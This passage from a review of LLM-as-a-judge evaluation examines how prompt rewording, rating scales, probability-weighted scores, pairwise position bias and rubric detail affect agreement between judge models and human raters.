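| Whether evidence supports an answer | 1–5 | 0.69 | 0.55–0.90 |
| Correctness of an answer | 1–5 | 0.47 | 0.20–0.85 |
| Same content as a reference reply | 1–5 | 0.39 | 0.23–0.54 |
| Interesting reply | yes/no | 0.39 | 0.15–0.55 |
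| Specific reply | yes/no | 0.39 | 0.23–0.55 |
| Understandable reply | yes/no | 0.31 | 0.15–0.60 |
| Overall quality, MT-Bench prompt | 1–10 | 0.28 | 0.20–0.42 |
| Quality of a dialogue reply | yes/no | 0.26 | 0.16–0.41 |

For comparison, when Subasic and colleagues kept the prompt the same but raised the temperature to 0.7, kappa between repeated runs was 0.39. Rewording the instruction therefore changed the verdicts about as much as a fairly ordinary amount of sampling randomness would.

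Some of the prompts in the table differ in more than wording. The original MT-Bench prompt lists helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail as criteria. One of its "rewordings" lists clarity, usefulness and appropriateness, and another lists accuracy and completeness. A clear but inaccurate answer should score differently under those two, so part of the low agreement on MT-Bench is probably due to the change in criteria. Fleiss' kappa also counts a move from 7 to 8 as a complete disagreement, which is harsh on a ten-point scale. The correctness prompts are better evidence of the effect of wording because all five have the same criteria, including special attention to numbers and dates. Their average of 0.47 is still far below both baselines.

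It was hard to predict which wordings would agree. Pairs of wordings with more similar meanings, as measured by the program, did not agree more often (the correlation was −0.11). The researchers also examined six prompt features, including the role given to the judge, the layout of the criteria and the formality of the language, but none consistently made different models agree more.

### Why the paper has two figures

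In the paper's headline, kappa falls from 0.89 to 0.24, not to 0.40. No average of the figures in the table can be 0.24, because the lowest is 0.26. The table leaves out the judges that rated summaries, and very low agreement for those judges could explain part of the gap, but not all of it. The paper also gives an overall kappa of 0.21 for the yes/no tasks alone, which included none of the summary judges, while the four yes/no rows in the table average 0.34.

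The most likely reason is that the headline figure of 0.24 mixes two sources of disagreement. A chart caption describes the low consistency as "both across models and prompts", which suggests that the figure compares verdicts from different models as well as from different wordings. The table's figure of 0.40 compares wordings within one model. The baseline of 0.89 also comes from single models, so it should be compared with 0.40, and the loss due to wording is about 0.5 rather than 0.65.

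### The same correlation from different verdicts

Three of the datasets have public human ratings, so Subasic and colleagues could check whether any rewording improved the judge's agreement with people. Pearson's r with the human ratings was 0.42 for the original prompt and 0.44 for the best rewording on the first dataset, 0.47 and 0.49 on the second, and 0.49 for both on the third. The best rewording was not the same for all three datasets.

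Suppose people accept responses 1 to 5 and reject responses 6 to 10. The judge gets responses 1 and 6 wrong under wording A, and responses 2 and 7 wrong under wording B.

| | Accepted responses | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | |
| Judge, wording A | 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 0.6 |
| Judge, wording B | 1, 3, 4, 5, 7 | 0.6 |

Under both wordings, the judge agrees with people on eight responses out of ten, but its two errors fall on different responses. Its verdicts under A and B therefore differ on four responses (1, 2, 6 and 7), and kappa between the two wordings is only 0.2.

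This is possible because two sets of scores can each correlate moderately with human ratings without correlating with each other. If both have a correlation of $r$ with the human ratings, the correlation between them can be as low as $2r^2 - 1$. For $r = 0.95$ the minimum is 0.81, so two wordings that both match human ratings that closely must also produce similar scores. For $r = 0.45$, which is typical of the three datasets, the minimum is −0.60, so the scores from the two wordings could be uncorrelated or even negatively correlated.

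Subasic and colleagues call this a lottery, partly because the original prompt came only third or fourth out of five. That overstates the stakes for correlation, since the best of five wordings will nearly always beat the original by a little, and the uncertainty ranges for the five ranks overlap completely. What does depend on the draw is the verdict on a particular response. That matters to someone who uses a judge to reject individual answers or to filter training data, and much less to someone who only wants to know whether the scores broadly follow human opinion. (Combining the verdicts from several wordings did raise the correlation.)

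The same distinction may explain why early work was more reassuring. In 2023, Chiang and Lee asked whether language models could replace human evaluators, and reported that their results held up when the instructions changed. As Subasic and colleagues point out, Chiang and Lee compared average ratings, which can stay the same while individual scores change.

### When the ranking of systems changes

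In a separate experiment, one judge model scored four systems under all five wordings, using 100 items per task, and the researchers compared the resulting rankings. For chatbot replies on one dialogue dataset, all five wordings gave the same ranking. Kendall's tau between rankings averaged 0.80 and 0.83 on two other dialogue datasets, and 0.64 for summaries. For the correctness of answers to factual questions it averaged 0.18, so two wordings put about 41% of the pairs of systems in opposite orders on average. GPT-4o ranked anywhere from first to third, and Qwen3.6-Plus anywhere from first to last.

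This seems surprising because, in the earlier results, individual verdicts on correctness were more stable than those on chatbot quality. One plausible reason is that the four systems were almost equally good at the factual questions, so a few changed verdicts were enough to reorder them. Running the same wording twice would show how easily the ranking changes without any rewording. The experiment also has no human ranking for comparison, so it doesn't show which wording produced the right order.

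### Separating the wording from the noise

Even at temperature zero, a judge may give different verdicts on the same prompt, for instance because the hardware doesn't always do its arithmetic in the same order. Agreement between paraphrases therefore reflects this noise as well as any effect of wording. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) removes the noise by also measuring agreement between repeated runs of the same prompt.

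The benchmark has 880 items from four collections with human labels. Judges decide whether a statement is true (250 items), rate the coherence of a summary from 1 to 5 (250), pick the passage more relevant to a medical query (250), or pick the better of two chatbot answers (130). Each judge evaluates every item twice under each of two wordings. The wordings are short and similar. For example, one wording for the true-or-false task is "Is this statement factually correct? Answer YES or NO only." and another is "Is the following statement accurate? Answer with one word: YES or NO."

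Their measure is paraphrase agreement minus repeat agreement, each of which they call a Judge Sensitivity Score (JSS):

$$\Delta\text{JSS} = \text{JSS}_{\text{para}} - \text{JSS}_{\text{rep}}$$

A result of −0.10 means that the judge matched itself on 10 percentage points fewer items after a rewording than after a simple repeat.

To see what this measures, suppose that on one item the judge gives answer $k$ with probability $p_k$ under the first wording and $q_k$ under the second. Two runs of the first wording match with probability $\sum p_k^2$, two runs of the second with probability $\sum q_k^2$, and one run of each with probability $\sum p_k q_k$. Subtracting the average of the two repeat figures gives

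$$\sum_k p_k q_k - \tfrac12\Big(\sum_k p_k^2 + \sum_k q_k^2\Big) = -\tfrac12 \sum_k (p_k - q_k)^2$$

The right-hand side can't be positive, and it is zero only if the two wordings produce exactly the same probabilities. Almost any two wordings will differ a little, so showing that the loss isn't zero proves little. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore ask whether the loss is larger than 0.02, the smallest they consider to matter in practice. They chose that threshold after seeing the results for the first judge.

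Under this formula, noise can also hide a real effect. A judge that always answers yes to an item under one wording and always no under the other has a loss of 1 on that item. A noisier judge that answers yes 60% of the time under the first wording and 40% under the second has also switched its usual answer, but its loss is only 0.04. In the coherence data, for example, Llama 3.1 8B matched itself on every repeat and on 66.8% of rewordings, a loss of 0.332. DeepSeek V4 Flash matched itself on even fewer rewordings, 61.6%, but its loss was only 0.054 because it matched itself on just 67% of repeats. The researchers therefore disregard any result where repeat agreement is below 0.90, which excludes 11 of the 98 results.

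The same effect appeared when Claude Haiku 4.5 was run as a judge through agent software that didn't allow control of the temperature. Its paraphrase agreement on coherence fell from 0.792 to 0.560, but the measured loss shrank from 0.206 to 0.124 because its repeat agreement fell even further. Anyone who looked only at the loss would have thought the judge had become more stable.

### What the rewordings cost

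The 25 judges come from eight vendors, and seven of the judges are Qwen models from Alibaba. Models from one vendor share training data and methods, so they can share weaknesses, and treating them as independent makes the results look more certain than they are. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore group the judges by vendor when they calculate the uncertainty. The last interval in this table follows from the standard errors they report for that grouping. The other interval shows how much the average might change if the same judges were given different source texts.

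| Task | Mean ΔJSS | 95% interval, other source texts | 95% interval, judges grouped by vendor | Loss above 0.02 after grouping? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | −0.181 | −0.191 to −0.167 | −0.25 to −0.11 | Yes |
| Factuality | −0.057 | −0.067 to −0.049 | −0.09 to −0.03 | Yes |
| Preference | −0.045 | −0.066 to −0.040 | −0.07 to −0.02 | Not established |
| Relevance | −0.034 | −0.046 to −0.030 | −0.06 to −0.01 | Not established |

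When the researchers treated the judges as independent, all four losses in agreement were significantly larger than 0.02. When they grouped the judges by vendor, only the losses for coherence and factuality remained significantly larger. The losses for preference and relevance may still be that large, but eight vendors are too few to show it.

Coherence was also the only task with more than two possible answers. When the researchers merged the ratings into high (4 or 5) and low (1 to 3), the loss fell from 0.181 to 0.074, so more than half of the loss came from having five options rather than two. Most of the changes were by a single point.

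Larger judges were not reliably more stable. The stability ranking of three Qwen3 models, with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters, changed from task to task. The choice of judge still mattered. On coherence, the loss ranged from 0.062 for Gemini 3.7 Flash to 0.332 for Llama 3.1 8B. An earlier claim that the task mattered more than the judge has been withdrawn. It was based on a version of the benchmark that tested three models from one vendor and included an instruction that reversed the meaning of "yes".

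These losses are much smaller than the results of Subasic and colleagues would suggest. The median judge in *JudgeSense* gave the same true-or-false verdict under both wordings on about 90% of statements. Half the statements are true, so this corresponds to a kappa of about 0.8, compared with 0.26 to 0.39 for the yes/no tasks in *Prompt Lottery*. Some of the gap must come from the material, since whether a statement is true is more settled than whether a reply is interesting. *JudgeSense* also changes less between wordings. Its prompts are single-line requests that keep the key term or swap it for a near-synonym, while *Prompt Lottery* also changes the judge's role, the layout and sometimes the description of the criterion. The loss in agreement therefore varies with the kind of rewording, and a team that only tidies up the phrasing of its prompt should expect something closer to the *JudgeSense*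 figures.

Both studies have to assume that their wordings mean the same thing. Bellibatlu and colleagues did not have anyone independently rate their 40 pairs of instructions, but they print all the wordings, so readers can see how close they are.

### Wordings tested against human labels

Paraphrase agreement can't show whether a new wording brings a judge closer to people. Arabzadeh and Clarke (2025) measured that directly for search results in *A Human-AI Comparative Analysis of Prompt Sensitivity in LLM-Based Relevance Judgment*. They gave 15 researchers and 15 language models the same guidelines and asked each to write three judge prompts: one to decide whether a passage is relevant to a query, one to grade its relevance from 0 to 3, and one to pick the more relevant of two passages. Removing unusable prompts left 72. Three judge models applied these to passages that professional assessors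 had already labelled for TREC, a long-running series of search-engine evaluations.

With GPT-4o as the judge, prompts written by language models led to an average kappa of 0.43 with the assessors on the yes/no task, compared with 0.27 for prompts written by people. Kappa also varied far more across the people's prompts, with a standard deviation of 0.31 compared with about 0.05 for the models' prompts, so some of the people's prompts left the judge agreeing with the assessors barely more than chance would. In the pairwise task, GPT-4o agreed with the assessors on 85% of pairs with the models' prompts and 58% with the people's. The people who wrote the prompts had all published on information retrieval and had worked with language models before.

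In Arabzadeh and Clarke's results for human-written prompts, agreement varied less on the graded task than on the yes/no task, contrary to their statement that graded judgements were the most sensitive to the prompt. The standard deviation of kappa was at most about 0.07 for any judge on the graded task, compared with 0.20 to 0.31 on the yes/no task. For two of the three judges, average graded kappa was 0.10 or less regardless of who wrote the prompts, so it had little room to fall.

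This effect on agreement with humans is far larger than the 0.00 to 0.02 that Subasic and colleagues found, but the two studies varied different things. Subasic and colleagues had a language model reword one working prompt, whereas each prompt writer in the search study started from scratch, so the prompts could differ in how they defined relevance, how much they explained and what output they asked for. The prompts written by models used more uniform language than those written by people, which may be why their results varied less. No prompt was best for all three judges, although UMBRELA, an established prompt for graded relevance, did well with each of them.

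In *PrExMe!*, Leiter and Eger (2024) ran an older and much larger search for good wordings. They combined 24 task descriptions, ranging from neutral to sceptical, empathetic and threatening, with ten output formats and three overall prompt structures, for 720 prompts in total. Seven open models used the prompts to score translations and summaries, and Leiter and Eger ranked the prompts by their Kendall correlation with human ratings. A task description's success in one prompt structure was a poor guide to its success in another. The ranking of output formats carried over better. All seven models are now well out of date, so the particular winners are of little use, but the finding that a wording's success may not transfer is consistent with the newer results.

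### Is the sensitivity an artefact of answer matching?

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that reports of prompt sensitivity are exaggerated. They tested seven models on six benchmarks, with 12 versions of the prompt for each. Many benchmarks score answers by rigid rules, such as searching for a particular letter or comparing the probabilities the model assigns to each option. If a new prompt leads the model to phrase a correct answer differently, these rules may mark it wrong. On a set of science questions scored by such a rule, Gemma 2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across prompts, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. When an LLM judge compared the answers with the correct ones, the standard deviation fell to half a point. The ranking of four open models also became much more stable, with the average rank correlation between prompts rising from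 0.30 to 0.92.

Bellibatlu and colleagues reply that this finding concerns the models being tested. Hua and colleagues reworded the questions those models answered, but used one fixed judge instruction per benchmark. Their results show that a judge can handle variation in how answers are phrased, but they did not test the effect of rewording the judge's own instruction. Their judge also had an easy task, since it was given the correct answer and only needed to decide whether the response matched.

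The reply is right about what the experiment tested, but the same problem can arise one step later, when a program reads the judge's verdict. *JudgeSense* counts an answer that the program can't read as a disagreement. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave unreadable answers to the relevance questions 33% of the time under one wording and 12% under the other. Much of its apparent sensitivity on that task therefore came from format, and *JudgeSense* excludes the result from its main analysis. Format can't explain the largest loss, which was on coherence, because almost all the answers there were single digits and less than 1% of each judge's answers were unreadable.

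### People given the same changes

A judge's sensitivity to wording would be less worrying if people reacted the same way. Li, Papay and Klinger (2025), in *Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?*, gave people and five open models the same altered instructions for two tasks, rating how offensive a text is and naming the emotion in it. Each task had a basic instruction and nine variants. Some made small changes, such as adding "or" to the list of labels, misspelling a label, or reversing the order of the labels. Others replaced the labels, added definitions, or added a request to state confidence. Ten people labelled each text under each instruction, and nobody saw more than one version of a task. The models answered 100 times per text, at a temperature of 0.6.

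The researchers compared the spread of answers under each variant with the spread under the basic instruction, using Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the two are identical. The average was 0.32 for people and 0.22 for the models. The higher average doesn't mean people were more sensitive, because two groups of ten would differ noticeably even if they had read the same instruction. The divergence hardly depended on the variant for people (standard deviation 0.03) but varied much more for the models (0.14), which is more informative than the difference in averages.

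In significance tests, people's answers in the offensiveness task changed detectably when the labels were replaced or reversed, and when the instruction included definitions or asked for confidence. In the emotion task, their answers changed when the labels were replaced or misspelt, and when the instruction asked them to be careful. Adding "or" made no detectable difference in either task, and it barely affected the models either. Li and colleagues conclude that people cope better than models with misspellings and reversed labels. This may be true on average, but each of these changes detectably affected people's answers in one of the two tasks.

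These models are small or old by current standards, and both tasks are matters of opinion. Still, the results suggest that people share some of a judge's sensitivity to wording, particularly when the labels change. Subasic and colleagues found that rewording lowered kappa by about 0.5 for their judges, while two annotation studies they cite found a drop of about 0.1 when guidelines for human annotators were reworded. Li and colleagues also found that the models' answers were often closer to people's when both were given the same version of the instruction.

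## Do the rating scale and the form of the answer matter?

A judge prompt can ask for the same judgement as a yes or no, a rating from 1 to 5, a rating from 0 to 100, or a choice between two responses. The form limits how detailed the answer can be and can change which responses rank higher.

Coarse answers produce ties. Suppose 100 responses are evenly spread in quality, and a flawless judge answers "yes" for the better half. Of the 4,950 possible pairs, 2,450 get the same answer twice, so the judge can't order them. With five ratings, each used equally often, only 950 pairs tie. Ties also limit correlation. With $k$ equally common ratings, the highest Pearson's r a flawless judge can reach with the underlying quality is

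$$r_{\max} = \sqrt{1 - 1/k^2}$$

If evenly spread scores are grouped into equal-width ratings, the correlation between the ratings and the original scores is 0.87 for two ratings (yes or no), 0.98 for five and 0.995 for ten. Going from two ratings to five can therefore help a lot, but going from five to 100 adds almost nothing.

In practice, judges tend to use some ratings much more than others. In *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Dou and colleagues, 2025), DeepSeek-V3 gave more than half of all responses a 5, while GPT-4o and Mistral Small tended to give a 4. If a judge gives a 3 to the worst 10% of responses, a 4 to the next 60% and a 5 to the best 30%, its highest possible r is 0.87, the same as for a yes-or-no answer. A wider scale doesn't prevent this, because a judge that answers only 70, 80 or 90 out of 100 is still using just three ratings.

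The meaning of the midpoint can also change with the scale. Three stars out of five suggests an average product, but 50 out of 100 is a poor exam mark. A 1 to 10 scale has no whole number in the middle, while the −3 to 3 scale that Vaugrante and Hagendorff also tried has zero there. Unless the prompt defines the midpoint, a rater may use it for "average", "good in some ways and bad in others" or "can't tell". *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* points out that forced choices cause a related problem, because more than one rating is reasonable for many items. If a person hesitates between 3 and 4 and writes 3, a judge that answers 4 counts as wrong.

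### Three scales, twelve people and six models

*Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the most direct comparison of scales. Twelve graduate students and six language models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and the much smaller Mistral 7B, rated 150 items, 25 from each of six benchmarks, on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. Every scale allowed fractions, so the scales differed in range but not in how fine a rating could be.

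The researchers averaged the people's ratings of each item, averaged the models' ratings, and compared the two with the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC). Apart from a small correction for the number of items, the ICC for two sets of scores is

$$\text{ICC} \approx \frac{2\,s_{hm}}{s_h^2 + s_m^2 + (\bar h - \bar m)^2}$$

where $s_{hm}$ is the covariance of the human and model scores, $s_h^2$ and $s_m^2$ are their variances, and $\bar h$ and $\bar m$ are their averages. Unlike Pearson's r, it falls when one rater is consistently more generous or spreads the scores more widely. For the earlier example of a judge that scored four responses one point too high, the ICC is 0.77.

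| Items | 0–5 | 0–10 | 0–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 150 | 0.853 | 0.805 | 0.840 |
| Sentence similarity (STS-B) | 0.905 | 0.878 | 0.928 |
| Toxicity (ToxiGen) | 0.862 | 0.832 | 0.834 |
| Moral choices (MoralChoice) | 0.891 | 0.843 | 0.857 |
| Summaries (SummEval) | 0.582 | 0.463 | 0.567 |
| Truthfulness (TruthfulQA) | 0.565 | 0.404 | 0.476 |
| Chatbot answers (MT-Bench) | 0.517 | 0.570 | 0.470 |

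The 0–5 scale came first overall and on four of the six benchmarks. The differences are small, though. The average gap between people and models was 11.1% of the scale's range on 0–5, 11.5% on 0–100 and 12.2% on 0–10. The main results have no uncertainty ranges, but if the ICC behaves like an ordinary correlation, 150 items give a value of 0.85 a 95% interval of roughly 0.80 to 0.89. With 25 items, a value of 0.5 could be anything from about 0.13 to 0.75, so the rankings for single benchmarks mean little. (Comparing the same items on every scale makes the differences somewhat more certain than these intervals suggest.)

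Li, Zhao and colleagues also repeated the test on two of the models at four temperatures. They conclude that the order of the scales was fairly stable, but 0–5 came first outright in only five of the eight comparisons. Gemini's ICC on the 0–100 scale ranged from 0.70 to 0.78 across temperatures, a larger difference than the overall gap between the best and worst scales.

The weak result for 0–10 may also be due more to the people than to the models. The models agreed with one another slightly better on 0–10 than on the other scales. The six men in the study agreed with one another less on 0–10 (an ICC of 0.84, against 0.90 on each of the other scales), and their agreement with the models fell from 0.84 on 0–5 to 0.75 on 0–10. The six women's agreement with the models fell only from 0.83 to 0.81. Because the people and the models changed scales together, the study doesn't show which scale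 a developer who already has human ratings should put in the judge prompt.

In *JudgeMoE*, Liu, James and colleagues (2026) left the human ratings unchanged and had six small open models, with 7 to 12 billion parameters, score the same material on scales of 1–3, 1–5, 1–7, 1–10 and 1–100. Each scale was the best at least once across 30 combinations of model and dataset. The best scale was also hard to pick in advance. In 24 combinations, they chose the scoring method on one part of the data and tested it on another, which gave an average Spearman's rho with human ratings of 0.187. Always using 1–10 gave 0.181, and always using 1–5 gave 0.149. Picking the best method with hindsight would have given 0.257. The right scale could therefore improve agreement, but choosing it with a modest validation set achieved little of that improvement.

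### Relabelled and reversed scales

Li, Dou and colleagues tested whether five judges' ratings depend on the order and symbols of a scale as well as on its descriptions. Their rubric described each score from 1 to 5. They listed the descriptions from 5 down to 1 or in random order, or replaced the digits with letters (E to A) or Roman numerals. Between 16% and 52% of the ratings changed, depending on the judge, the dataset and the alteration. But on the two datasets with human ratings, the Spearman correlation with those ratings rose or fell by less than 0.04 in 38 of 40 comparisons. Rewording the instruction also changed many individual verdicts but had little effect on correlation.

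Some of those changed ratings may be noise, since the study didn't repeat the original prompt. In *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) reversed the scale, so that "5 = Excellent" became "1 = Excellent", and converted the new scores back by subtracting them from 6. They measured the loss of agreement against a repeat of the original prompt, as *JudgeSense* does for paraphrases.

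Gemma 4 31B repeated 97.7% of its ratings of summaries when the prompt was unchanged, but only 80.8% when the scale was reversed. GPT-5.4 repeated 86.2% with the unchanged prompt and 81.9% with the reversed scale, so the reversal lowered its rate by about 4 points, compared with 17 for Gemma. Across seven judges and five benchmarks, the reversal reduced agreement in 34 of 35 combinations, and in 25 of them the loss was clearly larger than zero. Six of the seven judges were least affected when rating a summary's consistency with its source, and most affected when rating coherence or relevance, where the standard is vaguer.

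Averaging each score with a second one, given on a reversed scale and then converted back, raised Kendall's tau with human ratings in 13 of 14 comparisons, by 0.003 to 0.040. The averaged scores draw on two runs rather than one, so some of the gain could come from averaging out noise. That can't explain much of Gemma's gain of 0.015 on summaries, because a second ordinary run would have given almost identical scores. The reversed scale may have cancelled a bias towards certain numbers, or the half-points created by averaging may have broken ties.

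The order in which ratings are listed also matters. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) treated rubric scoring as a multiple-choice question and found that an option's position affected how often judges chose it. This held for six judges on four datasets, though the pattern differed for each model. The order of the criteria also mattered when one prompt contained several.

The Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that works on public participation in AI, ran tests with larger commercial models. Padolsey's *LLM Judges Are Unreliable* reports that judges gave one text an average sexism score of 1.68 on a scale from 1 to 5, but 3.17 on a scale from A to E. On the letter scale, A stood for high sexism, so the order of the scale may have caused part of the difference. The average score for clarity fell by about 3.5% when clarity came last among the criteria. When judges sorted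 ambiguous texts into categories, changing the prompt template or the order of the categories changed the result nearly every time, and for some models every time. Padolsey doesn't compare any of these results with human ratings, so the results don't show which format is best.

### Averaging over the judge's probabilities

One way to get finer scores from a coarse scale is to use the probabilities behind the judge's answer. G-Eval, a 2023 method for evaluating generated text with GPT-4, made this well known. It works as follows:

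1. The judge reads the prompt. Where the rating should appear, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary.
2. A program picks out the probabilities $q_1, \dots, q_K$ of the allowed ratings and divides each by their sum, so that together they make 1.
3. The program multiplies each rating $s_k$ by its probability and adds up the results.

$$p_k = \frac{q_k}{\sum_j q_j}, \qquad \text{expected score} = \sum_k s_k\, p_k$$

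Here is an example with two responses, after step 2:

| Rating | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| Most likely rating | 4 | 4 |
| Expected score | 4.3 | 3.7 |

A judge that reports its most likely rating gives both responses a 4. The expected scores put A ahead, because the rest of the judge's probability is mainly on ratings above 4 for A and below 4 for B. The method also works for yes/no questions. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) divides the probability of "yes" by the combined probability of "yes" and "no", counting every spelling of each. Two responses scoring 0.95 and 0.55 would both get a "yes", but this method ranks the first higher.

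Recent tests mostly favour expected scores over the most likely rating. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025), expected scores were more accurate in 92 of 120 comparisons. Liu and colleagues found the same in most of their runs. When they trained a small program to combine the scores of six judges, its average Spearman's rho with human judgements was 0.26 using only the most likely ratings and 0.31 using only expected scores. The method in *Beyond the Surface* also uses probabilities from the model's intermediate layers, some of which matched human scores better than the final layer did.

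The gain is small when the judge puts nearly all the probability on one rating, because the expected score then barely differs from that rating. A judge that has reasoned its way to a 4 puts little probability on a 3 or a 5. This may be why judges that answered immediately did better than judges that reasoned first in 30 of 40 comparisons of expected scores in the 2025 tests.

Expected scores also help some measures of agreement more than others. Liu and colleagues show that if a judge's probabilities match how often people give each rating, the expected score has the smallest squared error, but the most likely rating has the best chance of matching a person exactly. A study aiming for a high correlation should therefore use the expected score, while one aiming for a high kappa may do better with the most likely rating. The expected score also hides how spread out a judge's probabilities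 are. A judge that splits its probability evenly between 1 and 3 gets an expected score of 2, the same as one that puts all its probability on 2. If a judge is too generous throughout, its expected scores will also be too high.

### Scoring one response or choosing between two

Pairwise judging avoids the scale. The judge doesn't have to apply the same standard for a 4 from one response to the next, and differences too small to change a rating can still affect which response it picks. This probably explains part of the result in *TrustRoboReward* (Wang, Zhan and colleagues, 2026). They trained a model with 4 billion parameters to judge how far robots in videos had got with their tasks, and to judge answers to questions about the videos. It could give a rating from 1 to 5 or pick the better of two. On 1,000 random test cases, its Spearman's rho with human annotators was 0.42 for ratings and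 0.55 for choices. An earlier model, RoboReward, had 0.38 and 0.49, and every other model they tested also did better with choices.

However, the two correlations measure different things. Ratings have to be comparable across tasks, so a judge that scores one task too high and another too low will have a lower correlation. A choice compares two videos of the same task, or two answers about the same video, so that kind of error cancels out. The gap of 0.13 therefore combines the benefit of the format with the benefit of an easier comparison. To separate them, the researchers could have derived choices from the ratings and checked both sets of choices against the same human preferences.

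Ratings and direct choices often contradict each other. In the same study, the order implied by the new model's ratings matched its direct choices only 72% of the time, compared with 68% for GPT-5-mini and 57% for RoboReward. *TrustJudge* (2025) attributes much of this kind of inconsistency to reporting only the most likely rating, which gives the same score to responses that the judge would distinguish in a direct comparison. It uses the expected score instead. When Wang and colleagues applied TrustJudge to their finished model, accuracy on choices rose from 81.4% to 82.6%, but the ratings got hardly any closer to people's (74.5 both before and after, on a 100-point measure). The match between ratings and choices fell from 72% to 69%. They suspect that training had made the model so confident that its probabilities contained little extra information.

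Pairwise judging is also easier to mislead. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) added features that judges like but that don't improve a response. These reversed about 35% of pairwise preferences, compared with 9% of absolute scores. Absolute scores may be more stable partly because they are coarser. A slight advantage can decide a close comparison but may be too small to move a rating by a whole point. Even so, a chatbot trained on pairwise verdicts can learn to win by adding such features.

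### Position and the swap test

The order of the two responses also affects the choice. In the Collective Intelligence Project's tests, eight models chose the second response about 61% of the time overall. Changing the labels from "Response A" and "Response B" to "(A)" and "(B)" could shift this rate by 5 to 10 percentage points or more. Labels with no natural order, such as "ID_123", reduced the preference by 4 to 7 points but often didn't remove it. With the "(A)" and "(B)" labels, an instruction to avoid position bias increased the preference for the second response by more than 5 points. Padolsey therefore recommends testing such instructions before relying on them, and prefers pointwise scoring for rankings.

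The usual remedy is to ask twice, with the responses swapped the second time. *Benchmarking LLM-based Relevance Judgment Methods* (2025), a study of search results, counts a document as more relevant only if it wins in both positions. Suppose a judge can't tell two responses apart and picks the second position 61% of the time, independently each time. A given response wins both times with probability 0.39 × 0.61, or 24%. This is the same for both responses, so the second position no longer gives an advantage. But 48% of such pairs still get a winner by chance, and the other 52% become ties. If the judge always picked the second position, every pair would be a tie.

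Judging each pair in both orders removes a consistent preference for one position, but it doesn't make a weak judge accurate. It also doubles the number of judge calls and produces more ties, which can lower measured agreement if the human raters had to pick a winner. If the judge's probabilities are available, a developer can avoid nearly all ties by averaging each response's probability of winning over the two orders.

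### When only some forms of a question match people

Even a yes/no question can be asked in several forms. *Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) compares them because some American judges have consulted chatbots about the ordinary meaning of words in legal texts. The study used 138 short stories about insurance claims. In one, the policy covers "accessories" in a car, and the reader must decide whether that includes a damaged GPS device. In an earlier survey, about 30 people per story had answered yes, no or "can't decide". The researchers gave each story to 15 language models with nine forms of the question, including "is John covered", "is John not covered", "do you disagree that John is not covered", and a choice between options A and B.

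The model's score was the difference between its probabilities of "covered" and "not covered", and this was compared with the share of people who had answered "covered". Agreement was measured by $R^2$, the square of Pearson's r, which does not show whether the correlation is positive or negative. Only two models exceeded 0.5 with any form of the question: GPT-4 with 0.60 (an r of about 0.77) and Llama 3.3 70B with 0.52 (about 0.72). Both did best with the plain question "is John covered by the insurance—yes or no?", which was also the closest to what people had been asked.

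With some negated questions, the correlation turned negative. For Llama, $R^2$ was 0.18 in one such case (r ≈ −0.42). A model that overlooks part of the question would produce this result. When asked whether it disagrees that John is not covered, a model that thinks he is covered should answer "yes", but if it misses the word "disagree", it will answer "no". The researchers note that double negatives are hard for people too, but the survey used only one form of the question, so there is no human result to compare with.

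A positive correlation didn't guarantee sensible verdicts either. When Llama was asked whether it agreed that the person was *not* covered, its probabilities rose and fell with human opinion, with an $R^2$ of 0.26, but nearly all of them fell on the "not covered" side of the cutoff. With the plain question, GPT-4 matched the majority of people on 83% of the stories, compared with 61% for always answering "covered", but only after the researchers had used the human answers to move the cutoff. GPT-4 gave the same verdict under all nine forms for just five of the 138 stories. All the models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may handle negation better.

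## Do detailed criteria, examples and reasoning bring a judge closer to people?

When a judge's scores match human ratings poorly, developers often lengthen its prompt. They name the quality they want rated, describe what each score requires, add scored examples or a reference answer, or tell the judge to reason before scoring. In controlled comparisons, these additions help little when the quality is familiar, such as fluency, but can help a lot when what the raters were looking for could not be inferred without them.

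### Four levels of instruction

Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Evaluator*, gave six models three prompts of increasing detail. The generic prompt asks for the quality of a response from 1 to 5. The next adds the name of a criterion, such as "fluency", without defining it. The full rubric adds the definition and the score descriptions from the human raters' guidelines. A fourth level gives no instruction and uses a statistic called perplexity instead. The models judged summaries, conversations, stories and problem solutions from eight datasets, with human ratings on 34 criteria. The table shows how the results at each level correlate with those ratings (Pearson's r).

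| Judge | No instruction (perplexity) | Generic prompt | Criterion named | Full rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | – | 0.414 | 0.468 | 0.469 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | – | 0.269 | 0.310 | 0.313 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.295 | 0.299 | 0.349 | 0.367 |
| Phi-3 Medium | 0.289 | 0.324 | 0.367 | 0.334 |
| Mistral | 0.324 | 0.261 | 0.259 | 0.311 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.288 | 0.256 | 0.294 | 0.352 |

Murugadoss and colleagues put the overall gain from more detailed rubrics at no more than about 4%. Averaged over the six models, r rose from 0.304 to 0.341 when the prompt named the criterion, and to 0.358 with the full rubric, so naming the criterion accounted for most of the improvement. The rubric helped the two smallest models most and made Phi-3 worse. It also raised r from 0.27 to 0.34 on one set of stories, where the criteria were unusual, but only from 0.37 to 0.38 on news summaries.

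Correlation may also fail to capture all of a rubric's effect, since a judge can become stricter without ranking the responses differently. Vaugrante and Hagendorff, for example, found that when judges classified answers as accurate or not, detailed prompts cut their leniency by 28.9 percentage points but rarely changed their accuracy.

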